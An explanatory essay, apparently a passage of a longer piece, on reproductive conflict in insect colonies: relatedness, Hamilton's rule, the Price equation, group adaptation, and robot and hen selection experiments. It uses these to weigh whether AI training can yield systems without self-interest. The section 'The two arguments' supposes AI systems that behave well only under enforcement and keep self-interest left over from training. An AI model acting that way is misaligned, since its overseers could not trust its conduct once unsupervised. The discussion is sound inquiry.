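# What conflict inside insect colonies reveals about whether selection produces selfless agents

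## Insect colonies, relatedness and what self-interest means in evolution

Ants, termites and some bees and wasps live in eusocial colonies. In these colonies generations overlap, members share brood care, and a few members reproduce while the rest mainly work. Biologists treat the workers as the standard example of altruism in animals, because they spend their lives raising young that are not their own. Colonies also have internal conflict. In many species workers can lay eggs, other workers often destroy those eggs, and a few genetic lines live off the colonies they belong to.

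These conflicts also bear on whether training can produce AI systems with no self-interest. Natural selection and AI training are both optimization processes, in which variants that do better on some measure persist and the others disappear. If selection has produced workers with no self-interest, training might produce AI systems with none, but if selection has failed to do so after a very long time, perhaps trained systems will keep some self-interest too. Judging either inference requires some biology.

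A honey bee colony consists of a queen, her many worker daughters, and males called drones. The queen lays the eggs, and the workers build and defend the nest, care for the brood and collect food. Workers do not mate, but they have ovaries, and unfertilised eggs can develop into males, so a worker can have sons. According to the University of Sussex's *Conflict resolution*, an overview from a bee research group, about 99.9 per cent of workers do not try to reproduce, and other workers kill 99 per cent of the eggs that the rest lay. Biologists call this behaviour worker policing.

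Some workers give up much more than sons. AntWiki's *The Ants Chapter 4*, from the 1990 reference book by Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson, describes the desert ant *Cataglyphis bicolor*, whose foragers can expect to live six days once they start searching for food far from the nest. In that time, each brings home 15 to 20 times her own weight in food. When sufficiently provoked, workers of one tropical Asian ant contract their abdomens until the body wall bursts, covering the attacker in a sticky secretion. Darwin saw workers that leave no offspring as a "special difficulty" for his theory, because they cannot pass on whatever makes them good workers. He answered that selection can act on families. A cattle breeder who likes the meat of a slaughtered animal breeds more cattle from the same stock, and a fertile queen can likewise pass on traits that show only in her sterile daughters.

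### Haplodiploidy and relatedness

Without genetics, Darwin could not say how many of her genes a worker shares with the young she raises. In ants, bees and wasps, this depends on haplodiploidy, an unusual system of sex determination. As *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* explains, a fertilised egg becomes a female with two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent, and an unfertilised egg becomes a male with a single set from his mother. A male therefore has no father and no sons, and his sperm all carry the same genes because he has only one set to copy.

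Relatedness, written *r*, is how much more likely than chance two individuals are to share copies of a gene through common descent. One version, given in Rubin's *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* (2024), defines *r* as the probability that an animal's social partner has some trait if the animal has it, minus the probability that the partner has it if the animal doesn't. If bearers of a gene for helping interact with other bearers 60 per cent of the time, and non-bearers interact with bearers 10 per cent of the time, *r* is 0.5. If both figures were 60 per cent, *r* would be zero even though the gene was common, because bearers and non-bearers would be equally likely to receive the help.

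Within a family, one can calculate *r* from the pedigree as the probability that a given relative inherited the same copy of a gene picked at random from a worker. The gene came from the queen with probability ½. She has two copies of every gene and passes on one at random, so another child of hers has the same copy with probability ½. Otherwise, the gene came from the worker's father. All his other daughters then have it too, but the worker's brothers have no father and cannot inherit it this way. A nephew inherits each of his mother's gene copies with probability ½.

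| Relative of a worker | Working | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Her own son | she passes on half her genes | 0.5 |
| Full sister | (½ × ½) + (½ × 1) | 0.75 |
| Full sister's son | 0.75 × ½ | 0.375 |
| Brother | (½ × ½) + (½ × 0) | 0.25 |
| Half-sister (same queen, different father) | (½ × ½) + (½ × 0) | 0.25 |
| Half-sister's son | 0.25 × ½ | 0.125 |

A worker is thus twice as closely related to her own son as to a brother. Her relatedness to other workers' sons depends on how many males the queen mated with. *Do social insects support Haig's kin theory* notes that buff-tailed bumblebee queens mate with one male, so all the workers are full sisters, and a worker is more closely related to a nephew (0.375) than to a brother (0.25). Honey bee queens mate with 12 males on average, according to *Strength surpasses relatedness*, a paper on how workers choose which larvae to raise as queens. If *n* males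 father equal shares of the daughters, a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is 1/8 + 1/(4*n*), which equals 0.25 when *n* is 2 and falls to about 0.15 when *n* is 12. A honey bee worker is therefore most closely related to her own sons, then to the queen's sons, and then to other workers' sons.

Biologists once gave much more importance to the 0.75 relatedness between full sisters than they do now. William Hamilton, the biologist who put relatedness at the centre of the subject in 1964, suggested that females more closely related to their sisters than to their own daughters (0.5) should evolve into workers more readily. Textbooks repeated the idea until, as *The evolution of eusociality* (Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson, 2010) recounts, too many eusocial animals were found to have ordinary two-parent inheritance, among them shrimps, beetles and mole rats. Termites had never fitted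 the idea either. Workers also raise brothers as well as sisters, and their average relatedness to equal numbers of each is 0.5, the same as to their own young. Haplodiploidy matters here mostly because it lets an unmated worker have sons.

### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

Hamilton's broader idea survived. An animal can spread its genes by having offspring or by helping relatives have them, and inclusive fitness counts both: it is the individual's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and, weighted by relatedness, through relatives. From this comes Hamilton's rule. Selection favours an act that costs the actor *c* offspring and gives a recipient *b* additional offspring when

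*rb* > *c*.

Suppose a worker could either lay one egg that would become an adult son or spend the same effort on the nest, which would let the queen raise three more sons. The worker's relatedness to the queen is 0.5, since half her genes came from the queen. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, *rb* is 1.5, which is more than 1, so selection favours working. Counting relatedness to the young gives the same result, since three brothers at 0.25 each total 0.75, compared with 0.5 for one son. The two options would be equal if the worker's effort yielded two extra brothers, and if it yielded only one, *rb* would be 0.5 and selection would favour laying. In a species with two-parent inheritance, *r* between first cousins is 1/8, so selection would favour helping a cousin only if the benefit exceeded eight times the cost.

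The theory explains both the sacrifice and the temptation to act selfishly with one inequality. High relatedness does not guarantee helping, which can evolve even when relatedness is low if the benefit is large enough.

Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, quote Hamilton's method for calculating inclusive fitness, which starts with the offspring an individual actually has, removes the effects of its social environment, and then adds the harm and benefit the individual causes to others, each multiplied by relatedness. They interpret this as removing only the effects peculiar to the individual's own surroundings, not those of conditions that everyone in the population shares. Their example shows why the removal is needed. In it, a gene reduces its bearer's offspring by *c* and increases the total offspring of the bearer's full siblings by *b*, with *r* =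 ½. The siblings often carry the gene too, so the bearer also receives help worth ½*b* on average. Counting both the help the bearer gives, ½*b* after weighting by relatedness, and the ½*b* it receives would suggest that the gene spreads whenever *b* > *c*. The correct condition is ½*b* > *c*. Counting the same offspring twice therefore halves the benefit that altruism appears to need in order to evolve.

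### Interests and wants

A worker doesn't have to want anything for biologists to say that she has an interest in laying eggs, or even an incentive to. Behavior is biologically altruistic if it lowers the actor's expected number of offspring and raises someone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* (2003) stresses that this involves no conscious intention to help. Biological selfishness is also defined by expected offspring and involves no conscious intention.

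An interest, in this sense, is a fact about which heritable tendencies would spread. Suppose some workers carry a gene variant that makes their ovaries grow when the queen's scent fades. In colonies that lose their queen, these workers leave a few more sons than their nestmates. Half the sons carry the variant, and over many generations it becomes common. Workers now lay eggs when the scent fades, as if they were trying to have sons, though no worker needed any idea of a son or any feeling about having one. Wild and West treat this "as if" description as a useful approximation. AntWiki's chapter adds that an allele (one version of a gene) that causes self-sacrifice is still "selfish", because it spreads by promoting its own copies in relatives.

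Two members of a colony have a conflict of interest when selection on one favours an outcome that selection on the other opposes. For example, a cell in the comb may have room for one male egg, which either the queen or one of her worker daughters could lay. Each female's relatedness is 0.5 to her own son and 0.25 to the other's son, so each would pass on more of her genes if the egg were hers. The conflict exists even if neither is aware of it and the worker never lays.

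### The dispute over inclusive fitness

Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson disputed this way of reckoning in 2010, arguing that inclusive fitness is "just another way of accounting", and a limited one. They held that it gives the same answer as a standard model of natural selection when effects on fitness add up and selection is weak, but that it can fail in other cases. They also held that relatedness is a consequence of eusociality and does not drive its evolution, and that workers "are not independent agents", because a worker's properties depend on the queen's genes and the sperm she has stored. The paper caused a stir partly because Wilson had once been a leading proponent of Hamilton's theory. Woodford (2019), in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, reports that one critical response carried 137 signatures.

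The reply most relevant here is *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality* (Liao, Rong and Queller, 2015), which modified the critics' own model. In the simpler version of that model, helpers were always genetically identical to the mother they helped, so it could not show how relatedness (*r*) affects helping. Liao, Rong and Queller let *r* vary by allowing some offspring to move to other nests before deciding whether to stay and help. At *r* = 0, helping did not evolve even when it raised the queen's birth rate a thousandfold. They then compared a gene that acts in the offspring with one that acts in the queen and makes her offspring help. Helping evolved under much broader conditions when the gene acted in the queen, except at *r* = 1, where the conditions were the same. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant*, objected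 that the new models describe hypothetical phenomena with no bearing on how eusociality evolved. The argument continues, and Wild and West's paper of November 2026 answers a different group of critics, who want to replace inclusive fitness with a measure that does not strip out the effects of others on an individual's own reproduction.

The dispute over Hamilton's method does not change the observation that workers of many species lay eggs. Both methods try to calculate whether a gene that makes workers lay will spread. The claim that workers are not independent agents would matter much more, because it would mean they have no interests of their own to conflict with the queen's. The model results of Liao and colleagues seem to refute this claim, since they show that it matters whose genes control the behaviour whenever relatedness is below 1.

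### Three senses of "selfless"

People who call worker insects selfless may mean any of three things. An agent is selfless in behaviour if it does not reproduce or take resources in ways that harm the colony. It is selfless in disposition if it would not do so even if nothing prevented or punished it. It is selfless in interest if its evolutionary interests do not diverge from the colony's success.

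A hypothetical honey bee worker that forages every day and has never laid an egg is selfless in behaviour. But if the queen and any nestmates that would eat her eggs were removed, and within a few weeks her ovaries swelled and she began to lay, that would show she had never been selfless in disposition. Her earlier behaviour would then be evidence about her circumstances as much as about her.

In a variation on this case, an accident during the worker's development has left her ovaries intact but broken the response that would have activated them. When the queen dies and the policing stops, she goes on foraging. She is selfless in disposition, but her interest is unchanged. She is still more closely related to a son than to a brother, and selection would still tend to favor a heritable variant that repaired the response in workers like her.

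For a worker to be selfless in her evolutionary interests, her relatedness to her nestmates would have to change. If she, the queen and all their nestmates were genetically identical, it wouldn't matter to the spread of her genes which of them laid an egg, unless one arrangement produced more offspring for the colony. Her interest and the colony's would then be the same, but she could still behave in ways that harmed it. For example, if a hormonal fault made her lay eggs the colony didn't need, she would waste its food despite having no interest in doing so.

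Each sense also requires different evidence. Observing a colony can establish selfless behaviour. Testing for a selfless disposition requires an experiment, or a natural accident, that removes whatever was holding the worker back. Identifying a worker's interest requires knowing relatedness and the gains and losses from reproduction, which watching a single worker cannot reveal.

### The two arguments

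The first argument runs from the existence of self-sacrificing workers to the possibility of selfless AI.

1. Natural selection is an optimization process with no foresight and no concern for producing selfless agents.
2. It has nevertheless produced workers that give up reproduction, and often their lives, for the colony.
3. So an optimization process can produce agents without self-interest.
4. Training an AI system is an optimization process too, and its designers have some choice over what it rewards.
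5. So training can produce AI agents without self-interest.

The essay *Biomimetic alignment*, posted on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar but broader argument. Nervous systems inspired artificial neural networks, so the essay proposes that evolution may already have solved some biological version of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Worker insects look like a promising place to find such a solution.

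The weak step is from premise 2 to premise 3. Premise 2 is about behaviour, but the conclusion people care about is at least about disposition, since nobody hopes for a system that behaves well only under supervision. If workers refrain from laying eggs because the eggs would be destroyed, the insects are evidence only that selection can produce good conduct under enforcement. Premise 4 raises a separate worry, because workers evolved from ancestors that reproduced for themselves, under a process that rewarded the spread of genes all along, and it is not obvious that anything in AI training has that structure.

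The second argument starts from the conflict.

1. Selection for the success of whole colonies has acted on social insects for a very long time. The earliest ants lived more than 110 million years ago.
2. In many species workers still lay eggs and destroy one another's, and some colonies contain cheater lineages, heritable lines whose members reproduce more and work less than their nestmates at the colony's cost.
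3. So long and strong selection for a group's success can leave residual conflict, meaning divergent interests and behaviour that serves them.
4. Training pressure, meaning whatever in training makes some behaviours or internal tendencies more likely to persist, is also unlikely to act only on what the designers intend.
5. So one should expect training to leave some self-interest in AI systems.

The two conclusions are compatible, because the first is about what training can do and the second is about what it will tend to do. Someone could consistently hold that selfless AI is possible but that ordinary training will not produce it.

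Premises 1 to 3 of the second argument are fairly well supported as biology, though species differ a great deal. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* notes that in some species workers have partly or entirely stopped producing sons. The problem is premise 4 and what follows from it. Training plausibly rewards some things its designers did not intend, but an unintended tendency isn't necessarily selfish. A model that flatters its users, for example, may not be serving itself. Conflict persists in insect colonies because workers are less than perfectly related to the queen's offspring, and a gene that makes a worker lay eggs can reach the next generation through her sons. For the second argument to hold, AI training would need a comparable way for selfish tendencies to be passed on.

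## When selection makes a colony act like a single agent

A tendency can spread inside a colony even though it makes the colony less productive, as when workers lay eggs instead of feeding the brood. Biologists call this within-colony selection. In between-colony selection, a tendency can become more common in the species while becoming less common inside every colony, because colonies with many carriers produce far more young. A colony looks most like one agent with one goal when within-colony selection has stopped.

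### The Price equation

George Price, a former chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, found a way to measure both processes on one scale in the early 1970s. For a population divided into groups, *The Price Equation Program* gives his equation as

Δ*p̄* = Cov(*w*, *p*) + E(*w*Δ*p*).

If the trait of interest is altruism and all groups start at the same size, the symbols have these meanings:

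- *p* is the share of altruists in a group, and Δ*p̄* is the change in the average share over one generation.
- *w* is the group's relative fitness, meaning its offspring per member divided by the average for the whole population.
- Cov(*w*, *p*) is the covariance of *w* and *p* across groups, which is positive when groups with more altruists have more offspring.
- Δ*p* is the change in the share of altruists inside one group.
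- E(*w*Δ*p*) is the average of those changes over all groups, with each multiplied by the group's relative fitness so that productive groups count for more.

The covariance measures between-group selection. The average measures within-group selection, as long as offspring inherit their parents' type.

For example, one group of ten might have eight altruists and another might have two. Altruists benefit everyone in their group, so a selfish member has 1 + 2*p* offspring, where *p* is the fraction of altruists in the group. An altruist in the same group has 0.4 fewer.

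| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists at the start | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Offspring per selfish member | 2.6 | 1.4 | |
| Offspring per altruist | 2.2 | 1.0 | |
| Altruists' offspring | 17.6 | 2.0 | 19.6 |
| All offspring | 22.8 | 13.2 | 36.0 |
| Altruists among the offspring | 77% | 15% | 54% |

Altruists lose share within both groups but gain share overall, because group A produces so much more of the next generation. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

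The equation splits the gain into a between-group term and a within-group term. Members of group A average 2.28 offspring and members of group B 1.32, against 1.8 for the population, so *w* is 1.27 in A and 0.73 in B. Each *w* differs from the average of 1 by 0.27, and each *p* differs from the average of 0.5 by 0.3. Both are above average in A and below average in B, so the covariance, which is the between-group term, is 0.27 × 0.3, or 0.08. Within the groups, the altruists' share falls by 0.028 in A and 0.048 in B. Multiplying each loss by the group's *w* gives about 0.036, so the within-group term is −0.036. The two terms add up to 0.044, which is the rise from 50 to 54.4 per cent.

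The altruists gain only because the groups differ. If each group had started with five altruists, the covariance would have been zero, and the altruists' share would have fallen from 50 to 44 per cent.

Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. The average altruist lives in a group that is 68 per cent altruist (counting itself), and the average selfish individual lives in one that is 32 per cent altruist. The difference, 0.36, is the relatedness within groups. Each altruist gives up 0.4 offspring and adds 0.2 to every member of its group of ten, a total benefit of 2. Altruism spreads because 0.36 × 2 is 0.72, which exceeds 0.4. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains that the two methods agree because they divide the same covariance between individuals' traits and their fitness. Kin selection divides it into effects on oneself and effects on relatives, while group selection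 divides it into differences between groups and differences within them.

Gardner also discusses critics who call the equation empty and compare it to a footballer saying his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner concedes that it predicts nothing by itself, since it follows from definitions alone, but thinks it valuable as a general definition of selection. The equation therefore can't show, for instance, whether the altruists in the example will gain again in the next generation, which depends on how the offspring form new groups. If the two groups stayed apart, altruists would keep losing share in each, average output would fall from 2.28 to 2.24 offspring per member in A and from 1.32 to 1.24 in B, and selfishness would eventually take over both.

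### Groups as fitness-maximizing agents

So between-group selection can be more than twice as strong as within-group selection, as it is here, while every group gets worse at producing offspring. Gardner and Grafen (2009), in *Capturing the superorganism*, therefore distinguish group selection from group adaptation. Group selection is a change in gene frequencies caused by differences between groups. Group adaptation also requires selection to shape the group's traits as if the group were trying to maximize its own reproduction.

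Gardner and Grafen make the "as if" precise by treating each group as an agent, an approach borrowed from economics. The agent's strategy is the group's phenotype (its observable traits and behaviour), its options are all the phenotypes the group could have, and its goal is the highest expected number of offspring. A group behaves optimally if no available phenotype would do better. Gardner and Grafen then ask whether this picture agrees with changes in gene frequencies, using six correspondences between the two. Five derive what selection will do from how well the groups are doing, and the last works in the opposite direction.

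| Correspondence | Clones | Competition fully repressed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| If every group does as well as possible, selection changes no gene's frequency | Yes | Yes | No |
| If every group does as well as possible, no rare new variant can spread | Yes | Yes | No |
| If all groups fall equally short, selection changes no gene's frequency | Yes | Yes | No |
| If all groups fall equally short, some rare new variant could spread | Yes | No | No |
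| If groups differ in success, each gene changes according to its covariance with group success | Yes | Yes | No |
| If selection is changing nothing and no rare variant could spread, every group is doing as well as possible | Yes | No | No |

Both favourable cases work by removing the within-group term. In the worked example, the loss of 0.036 in each group is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.16, which measures how mixed the group is, multiplied by the altruists' relative disadvantage, 0.4 divided by 1.8, or 0.22. In a group of clones everyone has the same genes, so the mixture is zero. If something guarantees all members the same expected reproduction, the disadvantage is zero however mixed the group is. Gardner and Grafen allow for sterile workers in this second case, because members need only have equal expectations beforehand, as they would in a fair lottery over who gets to breed.

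Repressed competition fails two of the tests because a better group may need a particular combination of members. Suppose a colony would do best if half its members carried a variant for guarding the nest, but a lone guard achieves nothing. When the variant is rare, each carrier ends up in a different group, so selection cannot favour the combination. The population can then remain below its best. Clones avoid this problem because one genotype determines the whole group.

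Clonality and repression also differ in how they affect members' interests. Clones have selfless interests, while members of a group with repressed competition may still have divergent interests but have lost the means to act on them. Each can then do better only by making the group do better, so they behave selflessly, but a member could turn selfish if the repression ended.

David Sloan Wilson, Elliott Sober and others set a lower standard. They treat adaptation as a continuum, in which a group is more of a superorganism the more between-group selection outweighs within-group selection. Gardner and Grafen were arguing against this view, and they seem to have the stronger case. On the continuum view, the groups in the worked example would be well on their way to being superorganisms, even though selection within them is reducing their output. Gardner (2015) makes the general point in *The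 genetical theory of multilevel selection* that unless selection within groups is absent, natural selection may favour traits that lower group fitness.

In practice the difference is smaller, because no real species has exactly zero within-group selection. Gardner and Grafen accept the agent picture wherever within-group selection has a negligible effect. They suggest that the picture fits honey bees because of worker policing, but that it clearly does not fit most species. They also deny that policing is itself an adaptation of the colony. On their account, a colony becomes an agent only after something has suppressed competition inside it, so the colony's goals cannot explain how the suppression arose.

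An experiment with cooperators that destroy themselves to help others shows how uniform a group may need to be. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* compares the two parts of the Price equation, selection between subgroups and selection within them. When every subgroup began with the same mix of types, their sum was negative and the cooperators could not persist. When subgroups were very small, most contained a single type, and the cooperators gained more between subgroups than they lost within them. Gains and losses balanced at an average of about 1.5 individuals per subgroup. An animal's body goes through an even narrower bottleneck because it grows from one cell, and Gardner and Grafen attribute the clonality of the body's cells to that bottleneck.

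### A queen and sterile workers

Members of an insect colony are seldom clones, and they do not all have the same chance of breeding. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2025) extends the theory to colonies in which a queen does all the reproducing. Eusociality is obligate when development fixes each individual's caste early and irreversibly, so that no worker can leave and found her own colony.

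Their model has many colonies, each with one queen and the same number of workers. Every individual has a genetic score for whatever trait is of interest, calculated from the gene variants she carries. To find a colony's score, Twyman and Gardner weight each caste by its reproductive value, the probability that a gene picked from the distant future descends from that caste today. Since only queens reproduce, this is 1 for queens and 0 for workers. A colony's genetic score is then simply its queen's, and the change due to natural selection is

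Δ*p̄* = Cov(*w*, *p*),

where *p* is now the queen's score and *w* the colony's expected number of offspring relative to the average. The within-colony term has gone. Colonies in the model do not interact, so each colony's success depends only on its own form, physiology and behaviour.

Twyman and Gardner consider three possibilities for whose genes determine those traits. In the first, the queen's genes determine everything, so the workers are in effect an extension of her body, as Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson had described them. Twyman and Gardner include this case to explore the logic and do not consider it realistic. In the second, the workers' genes have full control, and in the third, the queen and workers share control. All six correspondences hold in all three cases, so the colony qualifies as a fitness-maximizing agent in each.

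Worker control comes with one condition. Workers' genes can reach the next generation only as copies in the queen's offspring, so selection can improve worker behaviour only if the queen tends to carry the same genes. Twyman and Gardner express the response to selection as a product of three quantities:

effect of workers' genes on colony success × relatedness between workers and queen × genetic variance among queens.

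If relatedness fell from 0.5 to 0.05 and nothing else changed, selection would still favour whatever helped the colony, but the response would be ten times slower. At zero relatedness the response would stop, because although a colony with excellent workers would produce more offspring, those offspring would be no more likely than others to carry the genes that made the workers excellent. The same condition, that relatedness must be above zero, applies to the workers' part of shared control.

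Such low relatedness is enough because a sterile worker has no offspring to give up. This makes *c* zero in Hamilton's rule, so *rb* > *c* holds for any positive *r* and *b*.

The result depends entirely on that sterility. Suppose workers regain the ability to lay, and each son a worker raises means the colony raises 1.5 fewer of the queen's sons. Since a worker is twice as closely related to a son as to a brother, selection favours laying even though the colony ends up with fewer males. A variant that makes colonies worse can now invade a population of perfect colonies, and colony success no longer predicts which genes will increase. All six correspondences fail because each requires selection to respond only to colony success.

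Sterile workers in this model are therefore selfless, in the sense that they have nothing to gain at the colony's expense, even though they are not clones. This depends on the model's assumption that no mutation can restore their fertility. If one could, workers would again have something to gain, like the hypothetical bee whose ovaries were intact but never activated.

Twyman and Gardner also help their case by introducing a whole colony of the new type, perhaps by migration, to test whether a better colony could spread. Gardner and Grafen had introduced single variant individuals. Introducing a whole colony avoids having to assemble the right combination of members, and Twyman and Gardner suggest that the same change might make the two correspondences that fail under repressed competition hold. The assumption is reasonable for testing whether selection would favour better colonies once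 they existed, but it leaves open how often selection could build one from scattered mutations.

The model also leaves out sex, age and the unusual inheritance of ants, bees and wasps. Real sterile workers can still conflict with their queen over the ratio of males to females. Colonies in which one queen has a complete monopoly on reproduction are also rare, and Twyman and Gardner mention only some stingless bees and some ants.

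### Single mating at the origins of eusociality

Relatedness mattered a great deal when helping first evolved, because the first helpers could still have offspring of their own, though low relatedness may be enough to maintain a colony whose workers are already sterile. Boomsma (2009), in *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality*, argues that sterile castes arose only where parents mated for life with a single partner. Helpers are then as closely related to their siblings, on average, as to their own offspring, so relatedness cancels out of Hamilton's rule, and any lasting advantage to helping at the parental nest, however small, is enough to favor it.

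Multiple mating removes this equality. If a haplodiploid queen mates with two males, a daughter's average relatedness to an equal mix of sisters and brothers drops from 0.5 to 0.375, so she has to raise 1.33 siblings to make up for each offspring she gives up. With 12 males, the honey bee average, she has to raise about 1.85.

A team of biologists tested this idea in a paper published in *Science* in May 2008. They collected data on how many males females mate with in 267 species of eusocial bees, wasps and ants, placed the species on an evolutionary tree, and inferred their ancestors' most likely mating habits. The data covered eight of the nine lineages of these insects in which eusociality evolved independently. Single mating was the ancestral habit in all eight, with probabilities of error ranging from less than 0.0001 to 0.043. Queens that mate with more than two males, after adjusting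 for males' unequal shares of paternity, occurred only in lineages whose workers had already lost the ability to mate and found colonies.

This order of events fits well with Twyman and Gardner's result. High relatedness seems to have been needed while helpers could still leave. Once they could no longer leave, queens could mate with many males if that benefited the colony, for example by providing enough sperm for a larger workforce. The order is hard to explain if relatedness is merely a by-product of living in colonies, as Edward O. Wilson had proposed.

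Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee* reports Wilson's objection that the study lacked data on many lineages in which eusociality never evolved. Single mating could be common among solitary insects too, so the evidence supports it as a precondition for eusociality but does not show that it is sufficient. The study also could not establish whether single mating came before eusociality or evolved alongside it.

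### Foraging robots and caged hens

Simulations can vary relatedness while holding everything else fixed, which comparisons between species cannot do. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, evolved simulated versions of a small wheeled robot. Eight robots shared an arena with eight food items and earned points by pushing items to a white wall. For each item it delivered, a robot either kept the reward or gave it up, in which case the other seven shared a separate reward. A neural network controlled each robot's wheels and this choice, and 33 genes set the strengths of its 33 connections.

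Each population had 1,600 robots in 200 groups of eight. A robot's chance of passing on its genes was proportional to its own points, which included the rewards it kept and its portion of the rewards that others shared. Waibel and colleagues controlled relatedness by cloning. Groups of eight clones had a relatedness of 1, groups of seven clones and one outsider had about 0.75, and groups assembled at random had 0. They crossed five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit (*c*/*b*) and ran 20 populations for 500 generations at each of the 25 combinations.

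The first robots behaved arbitrarily because their genes were random, but foraging improved rapidly. Food sharing became the norm wherever relatedness, *r*, was greater than *c*/*b*, and nearly disappeared wherever it was smaller. Where the two were equal, the proportion of shared items stayed close to its initial value of one half and varied widely between populations, as expected if selection favored neither sharing nor keeping food. Unrelated robots hardly shared at all, even when the benefit of sharing was 100 times its cost (*c*/*b* = 0.01).

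Selection was strong in these experiments, but stronger selection did not make the robots more altruistic in general. Sharing approached zero as *r* fell further below *c*/*b* and 100 per cent as *r* rose further above it. The experimenters never scored whole groups. They changed only who was grouped with whom, which determined how much of the genetic variation lay between groups, where selection could favour sharing. Mutation maintained a little selfishness even in the most altruistic populations, as it can in clonal insect colonies.

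The experimenters chose the costs and benefits and made them additive, so the experiment could not test Hamilton's rule where benefits depend on how many others help. It did test whether the rule holds when genes have large, interacting effects. Single mutations changed foraging performance by more than 25 per cent in over two fifths of the robots tested, and most mutations' effects depended on which other genes were present, yet the rule still predicted where altruism would evolve.

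Other robot experiments also found more cooperation among relatives. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes one in which a small token rewarded only the robot that pushed it, while a large token took at least two robots to move and rewarded all ten in the group. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while related robots cooperated on the large ones to their own disadvantage. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots paired with clones evolved to help often, but robots with unrelated partners evolved to avoid helping, and after 500 generations they helped less than they would have by chance.

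An experimenter can also change the level of selection directly, by scoring teams instead of individuals. Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, compared both scoring methods in teams of identical robots and in teams of different ones. The combination that produced the best foragers depended on how much cooperation the task required, so selecting whole teams is not always better.

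Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, used group scoring on live animals. Hens crowded into cages can injure and kill one another, so farmers often trim their beaks. Starting in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, Muir housed the daughters of each father together in a cage and selected or rejected each family as a whole. A hen that laid more eggs by harming her cage-mates would have lowered her family's score. For comparison, Muir kept an unselected line in single-bird cages.

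| Annual figures for the selected line | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average survival | 169 days | 348 days |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

By the sixth generation, the selected hens died no more often in shared cages than the unselected hens did alone (9.1 per cent). Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, which surprised Muir. Longer survival accounts for most of the extra eggs. At the original laying rate, a hen that survived 348 days would have laid about 181 eggs.

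Muir concluded that trimming the selected hens' beaks would probably not reduce deaths any further. The hens are evidence about disposition because they could still have injured one another and apparently did so much less. But we can't tell from the mortality figures how much of the change came from gentler behaviour and how much from hens becoming better at withstanding crowding.

Muir also did not select a line of hens bird by bird in the same shared cages, so his experiment alone cannot show that group selection worked better than equally strong individual selection would have. Two experiments described in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* made that comparison. Michael Wade selected flour beetles for larger or smaller populations. Group selection worked in both directions, even though he had formed the groups at random, while individual selection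 had no effect. Charles Goodnight selected the small plant *Arabidopsis* for leaf area, which also responded to group selection but not to individual selection. This was probably because genes that gave a plant larger leaves tended to make its neighbours' leaves smaller, so selecting the largest plants also meant selecting those that most reduced their neighbours' growth.

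## Which workers still reproduce, and what sterile workers still contest

The colonies in Twyman and Gardner's model behave like single agents because their workers have no offspring. Most real workers can have sons, and while the queen is alive they produce anywhere from none to nearly all of a colony's males.

Geneticists can measure the share of males that are workers' sons because males have no father. A queen's son carries only her gene variants, so a male with a variant from the queen's mate must be a worker's son. Some workers' sons inherit only the queen's variants, and genetic tests cannot distinguish them from her own sons. If the queen and her mate differ at *n* independent genetic markers, the probability of this is (½)ⁿ, or about 3 per cent with five markers, and researchers can correct their estimates for it.

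*Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (Hammond and Keller, 2004) compiles data on who produces the males in 50 species of ants, bees and wasps whose workers have ovaries, using only colonies with a living queen. Workers produced less than a tenth of the males in 72 per cent of the species and more than half in only about 10 per cent. If relatedness alone determined who reproduced, workers would be expected to have many more sons. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, yet in 30 of those they produced less than a tenth of the males. One reason is that queens and other workers destroy many of the eggs that workers lay.

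### Colonies with a living queen

*Bombus wilmattae*, a bumblebee from the mountains of southern Mexico and Guatemala, is near the top of the range for the share of males produced by workers. In *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae*, Huth-Schwarz, León and colleagues (2011) traced the parentage of 115 males from five colonies and estimated that workers had produced 84.9 per cent of them on average. At least four of the colonies had a living queen, and the eggs were laid weeks before the queens died, so the workers were not reproducing just because they had lost their queen. Still, only four to eight workers per colony had sons in the sample, and Huth-Schwarz and colleagues estimated that about 4 per cent of workers successfully became mothers.

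Five colonies from around one village are a small sample, but an earlier study of another neotropical bumblebee, *Bombus atratus*, gave a similar figure of 90 per cent from watching which females laid. Most bumblebees that biologists have studied live in cooler climates, and their workers have fewer sons. Huth-Schwarz and colleagues list these figures alongside their own:

| Bumblebee | Males that workers produced |
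|---|---|
| *Bombus wilmattae* | 84.9% |
| *Bombus deuteronymus* | 30–50% |
| *Bombus hypnorum* | 20% |
| *Bombus melanopygus* | 19% |
| *Bombus ignitus* | 5% |
| *Bombus terrestris* | 4.3% |

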